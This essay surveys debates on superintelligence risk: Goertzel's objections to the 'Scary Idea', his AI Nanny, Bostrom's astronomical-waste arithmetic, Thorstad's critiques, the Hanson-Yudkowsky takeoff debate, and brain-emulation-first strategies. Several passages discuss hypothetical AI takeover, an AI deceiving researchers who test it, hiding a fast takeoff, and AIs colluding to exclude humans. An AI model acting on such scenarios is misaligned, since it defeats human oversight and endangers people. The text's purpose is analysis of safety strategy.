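Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 for years. In 2008 the institute, where Goertzel held the title of director of research, joined his company, Novamente, in providing the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI. The institute later dropped OpenCog. When Goertzel wrote about OpenCog in 2010, supporters of the institute told him they hoped the project would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was like committing the Holocaust.

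Goertzel answered with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" is that progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AI could cause extinction but not that it probably would. He could find no full statement of the argument, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard.

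| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Human values have always changed and taken many forms, and they are fairly robust. |
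| AI will probably have a hard takeoff at some point, and people will be unable to stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that starts without proven friendliness will probably end humanity. | Nobody can estimate this yet, and experiments with early systems will help. |

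In a conversation with Anna Salamon of the institute, Goertzel replied more directly to the premise about random minds, saying that nobody was proposing to build one. That is a good answer if developers can choose an AI's goals, but a weaker one if they can choose only its design and how to teach it, and have to find out its goals afterwards. *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a summary of the Scary Idea written in response to Goertzel, argued that AI would be unfriendly by default.

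He also doubted that an AI could be proved safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the current laws of physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to define the everyday idea of safety mathematically. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might permit a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to build. If he was right, requiring a proof would amount to a permanent ban.

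Goertzel wanted developers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, and study how they behaved. Scientists would use the results to develop a theory of AI ethics. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superintelligence, pause, or create a guardian AI to keep other technologies in check. He considered this much better than deciding in advance. He also weighed the harm of waiting, and wrote that people who held back beneficial AI because of speculative fears were killing his grandmother.

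The institute rejected this plan because it thought an early system might take off before anyone had learned enough from it. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI can be clever enough to teach researchers something useful while too weak to do much harm. Even if it can, the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems, since researchers can learn little about an AI that can deceive them by studying one that can't. AI companies have since followed the first part of Goertzel's plan, with commercial products instead of robot toddlers. They have not produced a settled theory, and humanity has not decided collectively what to do next.

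Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, still thought a guarantee unlikely, but they rejected the idea that the only choices were to hold AI back or to develop it recklessly. Their recommendations included keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with plenty of human involvement. They also wanted serious development to start early, while computers and other supporting technologies were still weak enough to keep progress gradual.

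### The missing argument for the Scary Idea

Goertzel complained that the institute had still not published a full argument for the Scary Idea, the claim that AI without proven safety will almost certainly kill everyone. Michael Anissimov, a staff member, had promised him one but never sent it. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, admitted that he had "the same complaint". He offered a newer paper, which argued that human-level AI might well arrive before 2100, that an intelligence explosion could follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with all three claims but pointed out that none of them was the Scary Idea.

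Their main disagreement was about goals. Goertzel thought that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He thought an intelligent system free to interact with the world would probably drift away from it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards. He argued that a machine with this goal would keep it, because it would see that changing the goal would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses.

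*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel answered that the possibility in principle did not matter. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", under which real systems of a given intelligence are much more likely to have some goals than others. He doubted that a superintelligence would keep the goal of calculating the digits of pi. A commenter replied that many intelligent people have happily devoted themselves to pi.

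Goertzel's thesis resembles the belief that Yudkowsky had abandoned, but is weaker. It could be true without making AI safe, because the goals that tend to go with great intelligence might still be bad for people. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his intuition, and he thought the institute had none for its own. In his view, the institute's reasoning supported only the claim that superhuman AI "might plausibly kill everyone".

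That weaker claim can still justify a delay. In the nanotechnology example, even a 50% risk from rushed AI, well short of near-certainty, makes it worth waiting for a careful project that is sure to finish first. Without the threat from nanotechnology, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait for any real reduction in the risk. Goertzel's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the institute's confidence and its demand for proof than to its case for working on safety first.

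He also said that a rough intuition is enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an airtight argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of how democracies usually work, but it may not be a good rule for a project that could kill people who never agreed to it. Many countries already require the makers of new medicines to show that their products are safe.

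### An AI to enforce the delay

By 2011 Goertzel had reluctantly come to think that some delay might be wise, although he did not believe governments could enforce it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) shared Joy's fear of what small groups could do with new technology, but thought nobody could stop its progress or watch everyone who used it. He suggested building an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes, and putting it in charge, for a limited time, of preventing disaster.

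This "AI Nanny" would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number that Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. Humanity would use the time to work out what kind of superintelligence it wanted. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that permanently prevents superintelligence.

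The proposal assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it redesigns itself. Goertzel's reason was that the Nanny would not redesign itself radically. But it would still be smarter than its makers, have power over the whole world and follow goals that they had written. To the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after switching it on, Goertzel replied, "Oops." When critics asked how anyone could state the Nanny's goals precisely, he called it a tough problem without a perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to be open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its goals, but conceded that it might also misunderstand the instruction to be open-minded.

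By the institute's standard, nobody could build the Nanny until they had solved much of the problem it was meant to give them time to solve. Goertzel instead asked whether it was better than the alternatives. He ruled out an ordinary ban because rivals would carry on, which was much the same reason Vinge gave. But a Nanny would require either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single group willing to impose it on everyone else.

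If the Nanny worked, few people would die because of the delay. One critic imagined that humanity might learn how to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. Goertzel answered that nobody would be dying in the meantime, because the Nanny would also have instructions to abolish disease and involuntary death. People would still die before the Nanny was built, which he thought might take a couple of decades.

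## Lost time against lost futures, 2003 and after

Bostrom's 2003 advice to build superintelligence carefully but soon left open what to do when care and speed conflict. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a second paper from the same year, answers that question for anyone who takes the impersonal view. It begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for hurrying. Stars are burning unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support vast numbers of people with good lives. Each year that humanity delays settling space, it loses lives that it could have created.

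Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second, or fewer.
4. Each star could therefore run 10^25 human minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38.
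5. If a life lasts a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a computer could be a person, he gives a lower bound. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay loses more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives. By either estimate, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

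### Why the arithmetic favours caution

Extinction would lose the whole of a future that could be very long, whereas delay would lose only part of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, and each century supports 10^38 lives, then 10^45 lives are at stake. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save 10^43 lives on average, as many as would be lost by a delay of 100,000 centuries, or ten million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

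The lower bound gives the same answer, because the number of lives per century appears on both sides and cancels out. The paper's enormous numbers show how much is at stake, but only the length of the future matters when comparing risk with delay. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that humanity loses only about one part in five billion of its potential each year as galaxies recede out of reach. At that rate, a reduction in risk of one percentage point is worth 50 million years of delay.

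Any delay that people might actually choose would lose only a tiny fraction of the future. Ten years out of a billion is one part in 100 million, so on the impersonal view a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers total risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

The reduction in risk has to be net of the risks that the delay itself adds. Nobody should wait ten million years to build superintelligence. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural disasters were at the upper bound cited earlier, one in 870,000, humanity would have about a one in 100,000 chance of surviving that long.

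The result also requires that distant lives count nearly as much as present ones. Bostrom notes that the waste would still be a huge loss with some discounting of the future, but the comparison between risk and delay is much more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay.

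### People already alive

Bostrom did not think the conclusion carried over to the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people. He considered that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

But some people alive today might live to see it, if superintelligence or another breakthrough stopped ageing. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance below 1%. If people could turn vast resources into much longer and better lives, even a small chance of billions of subjective years would be worth a great deal. They would have to survive until then to benefit, so this view favours speed as well as safety. In 2026, Bostrom worked out the launch dates it implies.

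*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI, argues that people should weigh the risk to those alive today against the billions of lives AI could save or improve. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life behind, but an AI that did so would still exist, and could build its own civilisation and settle space. The disaster would then be limited to the eight billion people it killed. The essay accepts a one-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but rejects a ten-year delay that cuts it by one point.

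Both judgements hold up if only present lives count. One percent of today's population is 82 million people, and 630 million people die in a decade at the current rate. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by nearly eight percentage points to offset them.

The argument's weak step is its claim that replacement by AI would not be an astronomical loss. Existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction, and an AI that filled the galaxies with paperclip factories would waste almost all of that potential. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the replacements would be conscious. According to the essay, assuming that only biological minds can matter morally is a confusion. That may be right, but conscious machines could still live miserably or pursue worthless goals, so replacement could be as great a loss as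 extinction.

### Whether surviving this century secures a long future

Bostrom's arithmetic treats survival as something humanity has to achieve once. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century.

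In this model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.01v/0.2, or 0.05v, which is the value of five years of civilisation, compared with Bostrom's ten million. A high level of risk therefore makes safety work less valuable, as long as the same risk returns every century. Thorstad shows that growth alone is not enough to make the argument succeed. If the value of each century rises with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth little more than half the value of the present century.

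The solution is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth under this assumption, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
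|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For the future to last a billion years on average, the risk must fall to about one in ten million a century. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Growing wisdom might help, but uniting countries that each have at least 5% of the world's population would make survival at most twenty times more important to whoever decides. Settling other planets would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which Ord estimates pose a risk of one in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad also criticises an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety.

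Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, says only that the arguments for expecting the time of perils to end are too weak when they do not appeal to AI. He leaves out the reason that matters most here, which is that an aligned superintelligence might end it by preventing wars, engineered pandemics and the launch of dangerous rivals. If it would, making its launch safer has lasting value and Bostrom's argument largely survives. But anyone who relies on this reply must also admit that delay prolongs the perilous period.

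Thorstad makes a related complaint about Bostrom's later estimate, in a 2013 paper, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The estimate assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) replies that even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. One generation could not deliver even this tiny reduction unless later generations kept their own risks extremely low.

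Thorstad also questions the number of future people. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion more births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then save at most 300 million expected future lives, fewer than the number of people who die in five years. Bostrom's lower bound, with biological humans around every star, is not so conservative, because it assumes that people will want enough children to fill the space. Thorstad suggests that digital minds designed to value expansion would be more likely to reach such numbers.

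### Very small chances of vast value

If 10^45 lives are at stake, an action with a one in 10^30 chance of preventing extinction saves 10^15 lives on average. By that calculation, it is better than an action certain to save everyone alive today. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of huge gains decide everything, and some think people should give such chances less weight or ignore them. Thorstad mentions fanaticism as a separate objection but builds his own case on ordinary expected value.

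The objection counts against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. It weakens the case for delaying AI much less. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a thousand can still think it worth waiting ten years to cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%. The objection also applies to the person-affecting case for speed, if that case rests on a very small chance of living for billions of years.

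### Whether faster progress has lasting value

Bostrom compared reaching a good future sooner with making it more likely. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, points out that people might also improve the future in other ways, and that the argument does not favour reducing existential risk over all of them. According to the reference entry *Speeding up development*, Beckstead distinguishes faster development from "trajectory changes", which include reducing existential risk, and from ordinary near-term benefits such as curing a child's blindness. A delay might therefore be worthwhile even if it left the chance of extinction unchanged, provided people used it to make lasting improvements to the world's values or institutions.

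Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that speeding up all progress has much lasting value. Progress has greatly improved people's lives, and he accepts that faster AI would hugely benefit people alive today. But science and growth must eventually level off, and people living long after that will be about equally well off whether it happened a century earlier or later. Faster progress also brings new dangers forward almost as quickly as the means to deal with them. Christiano therefore cares more about which kinds of progress come first than about the overall speed.

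Ord took the question further in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. He asks what would happen if all kinds of progress jumped a year ahead, and finds that the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. In this small example, the numbers stand for quality of life in successive years.

| Case | Without the jump | With the jump |
|---|---|---|
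| Quality keeps rising and the end date is fixed | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 |
| Quality levels off and the end date is fixed | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 |
| Quality keeps rising and the end comes a year sooner | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |

The date of humanity's end is fixed if the cause is external, such as the sun burning out. The date moves if people cause the end themselves, for example by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone. Advancing progress by a year then only brings the invention forward, and humanity loses a year that nothing replaces. Ord compares this loss to skipping an early song on an album. He does not claim to know which kind of ending is more likely, or claim that progress is bad.

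The second row shows Christiano's case. The gain is the difference between a year at the final level and a year at the present one, and it stays at two however long the final level lasts. If the final level is a settled supercluster, the gain is enormous in absolute terms but negligible compared with the whole future, as in Bostrom's result.

### What a long delay has to achieve

Ord's example moves everything together, whereas a useful delay must hold back dangerous AI while the work that makes it safer continues. Let r₀ be the risk of launching superintelligence now, r₁ the risk of launching it after D years, and h the yearly risk from everything else. If a successful launch ends the other risks, a delay improves humanity's chances only when

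(1 − h)^D × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀.

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and other dangers add 0.08% a year, the estimate used earlier. If a worldwide ban holds for fifty years but nobody learns how to make the launch safer, the total risk rises to 23.1%, because humanity has a 96.1% chance of getting through the fifty years and then an 80% chance of surviving the launch. The ban would still appear to work while it held, because no AI catastrophe would happen during those years.

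The fifty-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the launch risk below 16.7%, and a delay of a century only if it lowers the risk below 13.3%. After about 280 years, even a perfectly safe launch would not make up for the risk of waiting, unless people had also reduced the other dangers. A permanent ban is worse still, because at a risk of 0.08% a year humanity would last about 1,250 years on average. Bostrom's argument can therefore support a long delay, but not giving up superintelligence for good, unless humanity can become safe without it.

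The risk that matters is the risk at the eventual launch, whoever carries it out. If a ban stops careful developers and a careless one launches first, r₁ may be higher than r₀. According to the essay in favour of accelerating, a pause would also probably teach people little, since aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use. If AI is the same, halting it would also halt the learning. This objection is weaker against a delay that stops only the training of stronger systems, because engineers could keep learning from systems already in use.

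## Takeoff speed and the choice of route, 2002 to 2014

Delaying dangerous AI while safety work continues is an example of differential technological development, a principle Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He thought nobody could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential, unless it needed rare materials or big factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still have some influence on how soon each technology arrives, and so on the order in which technologies arrive.

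Suppose that nanotechnological weapons will appear ten years before any defence against them, and that each year of the gap carries a 2% risk of extinction. The total risk is 18%. Bringing both technologies forward by five years leaves that risk unchanged, because the gap is still ten years. Bringing only the defence forward by eight years shortens the gap to two years and cuts the risk to 4%.

Bostrom thought that if a country refused to join an agreement to limit nanotechnology until defences existed, the other countries should put pressure on it and, if everything else failed, use force.

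He counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up and, as in his 2003 paper, wanted it to come before nanotechnology. But he thought nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by whole brain emulation, because nanotechnology would make emulation much easier. The best order therefore depends on which route is safest, and that depends partly on how a takeoff would go.

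### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-improving AI

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropian list, on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his definition, under which an AI becomes far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. In the debate he also said that a foom lasting two years would support the same argument.

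Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with earlier sources of improvement. Natural selection produced ever more complex animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how selection worked. People produced ever better technology, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code, however, would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of the posts, compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which produces exponential growth, instead of spending it and getting the same amount every year.

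Technology already grows exponentially, so Yudkowsky expected the same change to produce faster than exponential growth. Suppose that chip speed grows as e^y, where y is the research time engineers have put in. For human engineers, y is ordinary time, t. For engineers who are programs running on the chips, research time passes at the speed of the chips, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at a finite time C. Yudkowsky did not expect infinite speed, and he didn't trust any equation to predict a real takeoff. He used the model to show how much the pace of progress depends on whether humans or programs do the research.

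His main evidence came from biology. Over about five million years, the brains of human ancestors grew roughly fivefold, and he saw no sign that each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection than the last. An AI might move onto thousands of times as much hardware in minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. It would also benefit from a hardware overhang, because computers had become very fast before anyone knew how to make them think.

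He concluded that self-improvement would either peter out or accelerate very rapidly ("go foom"), because a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A single processor of the time could perform about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he thought it would be a coincidence if takeoff fell within that narrow range. One commenter answered that a bond can pay any rate of interest, so there is no natural line between slow and fast. Another pointed out that humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, so at least the start of takeoff would happen at human speed. This is a strong objection to the coincidence argument, though it matters less as AI takes over more of the research.

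Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps using its tools to make better tools until it can take over the world. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own inventions in its work. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson thought useful tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had made his engineers only slightly better at inventing more tools.

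Hanson also expected very rapid growth. He thought history suggested that, within the next century, the world economy might shift over several years to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He estimated that an AI's capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Twenty brilliant insights that each doubled its power would increase it only a millionfold. Yudkowsky thought the AI would need two to six orders of magnitude after the critical point to reach nanotechnology, which would take it the rest of the way.

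This dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind intelligent. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the basic design, which a small team could transform with a few deep insights. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the detailed knowledge that a mind accumulates and that developers can share. Modern language models support Hanson in that they depend on an enormous amount of human writing. But they learn from it by general methods, unlike Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Hanson admired Cyc, while Yudkowsky expected nothing from it. Rival companies have also stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would have predicted. None of this settles how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research.

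### Whether developers could correct their mistakes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The important quantity in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a few neutrons came out late. With the same k but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated all this beforehand and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

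For AI, the equivalent of k is the return on reinvested intelligence. If it is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller improvement and the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, growth is rapid but manageable, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's position. If it is well above one, and the AI can reinvest without waiting for new factories, there is an explosion. Researchers have no theory like Fermi's for telling these cases apart in advance.

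In 2008 Hanson thought that developers who took the danger seriously would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down enough to keep track of progress. He worried most about the most overconfident project leaders. He suggested that developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. Insurers would then demand tests. Developers who feared being left behind could buy shares in each other's projects. These measures are sensible for large but limited losses, but insurance does not work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

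Yudkowsky thought that testing could not guarantee good values, because a weak AI under test is in a very different situation from a powerful one. He expected an AI to make perhaps a billion changes to itself, and wanted a mathematical guarantee that its goals would survive all of them. If each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be 63%. If developers could catch and repair nine out of ten such errors, the chance that at least one would remain uncorrected would be about 10%. This example assumes that the errors are independent and that any uncorrected one would be a disaster.

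Hanson asked why testing an AI through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its later values. Yudkowsky's point about changed conditions is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Hanson also noted that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before.

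Even if no single AI pulls ahead of the others, AIs as a group might outpace humans. Yudkowsky thought they could easily agree to cut slow, unproductive humans out of the economy. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to undermine those rights by robbing humans. His argument might hold for as long as the AIs could not build separate institutions.

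If Yudkowsky was right, almost all safety work had to come before takeoff, so delaying takeoff was valuable. If Hanson was right, much of that work could wait until there were real systems to study, and slowing the last stage would help more than postponing it. Years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still said it was probably not yet the right time for safety work.

### Bostrom's formula for takeoff

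In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the dispute into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent on improving the system, whether by the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself.

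Suppose that after the crossover the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = cI, and growth is exponential. With c at 0.46 a year, intelligence doubles every 18 months. But if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, then dI/dt = cI². Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − ct), which reaches infinity after about 26 months.

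Bostrom took the faster case seriously because, if constant human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, the system must be getting easier to improve as it gets better. The table adds a case in which the system gets harder to improve, and all three cases start at the same rate.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 26 months | About 2,160 years |
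| Stays constant | 18 months | 15 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion | 13 months | 26 months |

The first doubling takes about a year or two in every case, so people watching the early stages might not be able to tell which kind of takeoff they were in.

Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, which gives governments time to adapt and researchers time to try several approaches. A moderate one takes months or years, so people can respond, but mostly with tools and plans they already have. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends entirely on earlier preparations. Bostrom therefore classed a takeoff of several months as moderate, though most people would call it fast. He argued that a slow takeoff was less likely than a quicker one.

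Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one participant asked why such an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet on the way to human level, which is what later happened with language models. The same participant accepted that interest in a promising project would increase the effort behind it, but saw no reason to expect one project to rival the whole world. Another pointed out that nobody had a unit for measuring intelligence. Without one, the formula can help people say what they disagree about, but it cannot predict how long a takeoff will last.

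### The case for emulating brains first

To emulate a brain, scientists would scan a preserved one in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. This would require extremely advanced equipment but no deep new theory of intelligence. In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom considers three reasons to think emulation is safer than AI, and *Superintelligence 27* summarises them along with his doubts.

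Although human minds perform in familiar ways, developers would soon modify emulations of them, and nobody knows how the altered minds would behave. An AI could instead be designed from the start to be understandable.

Emulations might also inherit human values, but that may require a more accurate copy than employers need for useful work. Even an accurate copy might treat others badly, as humans often do.

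Takeoff might also be slower if emulations were only faster and more numerous than people, not much cleverer. A slower takeoff would be easier to control, but it would also give several rival groups time to become powerful, an outcome Bostrom thought was bad. According to the guide, takeoff might not be slower, because emulation might succeed quite suddenly. An almost complete copy of a brain may be of little use until the last missing part works.

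Humanity would still have to survive the second transition, from emulations to AI. Emulations could make it safer, since they would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. If the emulations were smarter than ordinary people, they might also be better at solving the control problem. And the group that developed emulation first might have a long enough lead to build AI without hurrying.

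Bostrom's greatest concern was that people trying to emulate brains might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Its makers could succeed without fully understanding how it works, and it might not inherit human values. As an example with invented figures, suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries 5% and the later move to AI carries 10%. The emulation route then has a lower total risk, 14.5%. But if neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk, and there is an even chance that emulation research produces it first, the total rises to 27%. With these figures, aiming for emulation is safer only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead is below about 22%.

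Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect, counting the second transition, was unclear. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubted that ordinary humans could solve the control problem. Hanson was more favourable. He preferred a future of emulations and thought that AIs modelled on them would be more likely to share their values.

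Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought much depended on computer security, because emulations are more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal.

Carl Shulman and Sandberg examined a similar problem in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If the software for human-level AI arrives long after computers are powerful enough to run it, developers can run a huge number of copies at once. For example, if the cost of computing halves every two years and the software comes twenty years late, the same money buys about a thousand times as many copies. These copies could immediately start work on better AI. This is a reason to develop the software early, while computing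 is expensive, but doing so leaves less time for safety research.

### Making people smarter first

Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points on average, and the best of a hundred about 19, if scientists could identify the relevant genes. Gains of that size would fall far short of superintelligence. Bostrom did not expect enhanced people to keep up with machines, but he thought it would be better if more capable people oversaw the transition.

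They would probably also build AI sooner. If they did both AI and safety research twice as fast, they would fit twenty years of preparation into ten. The launch would be no riskier, and humanity would spend half as long exposed to other dangers. The change would be harmful only if it sped up AI enough more than safety research to outweigh that benefit. Bostrom thought it would speed up safety research more, because developers can make progress on AI through trial and error and better chips, while controlling a superintelligence requires foresight.

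Enhancing people through embryo selection is slow because children take a long time to grow up. A child selected as an embryo in 2014 would still be at school today. AI has advanced much faster than either emulation or enhancement, so arguments for putting either first now depend on AI being delayed for a very long time.

### Why faster computers might be bad

In 2002 Bostrom listed information technology among the things worth pursuing as vigorously as possible, because it could make people collectively smarter. By 2014 he thought faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable, at least on the impersonal view, because it would bring superintelligence sooner and might make the takeoff faster by creating a larger overhang.

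Cheaper computers would also let developers succeed with less understanding. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom illustrates this danger with AIXI, a mathematical design for a superintelligent agent. He thought AIXI would destroy the world if anyone could run it. AIXI needs a physically impossible amount of computing power, but cheaper computers make other crude methods feasible, such as evolving an AI by trying enormous numbers of random variations.

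One argument for a hardware overhang is that a very fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single group ends up in control, which could prevent a struggle between rival AIs. This would help only if that group could control its AI and used it well.

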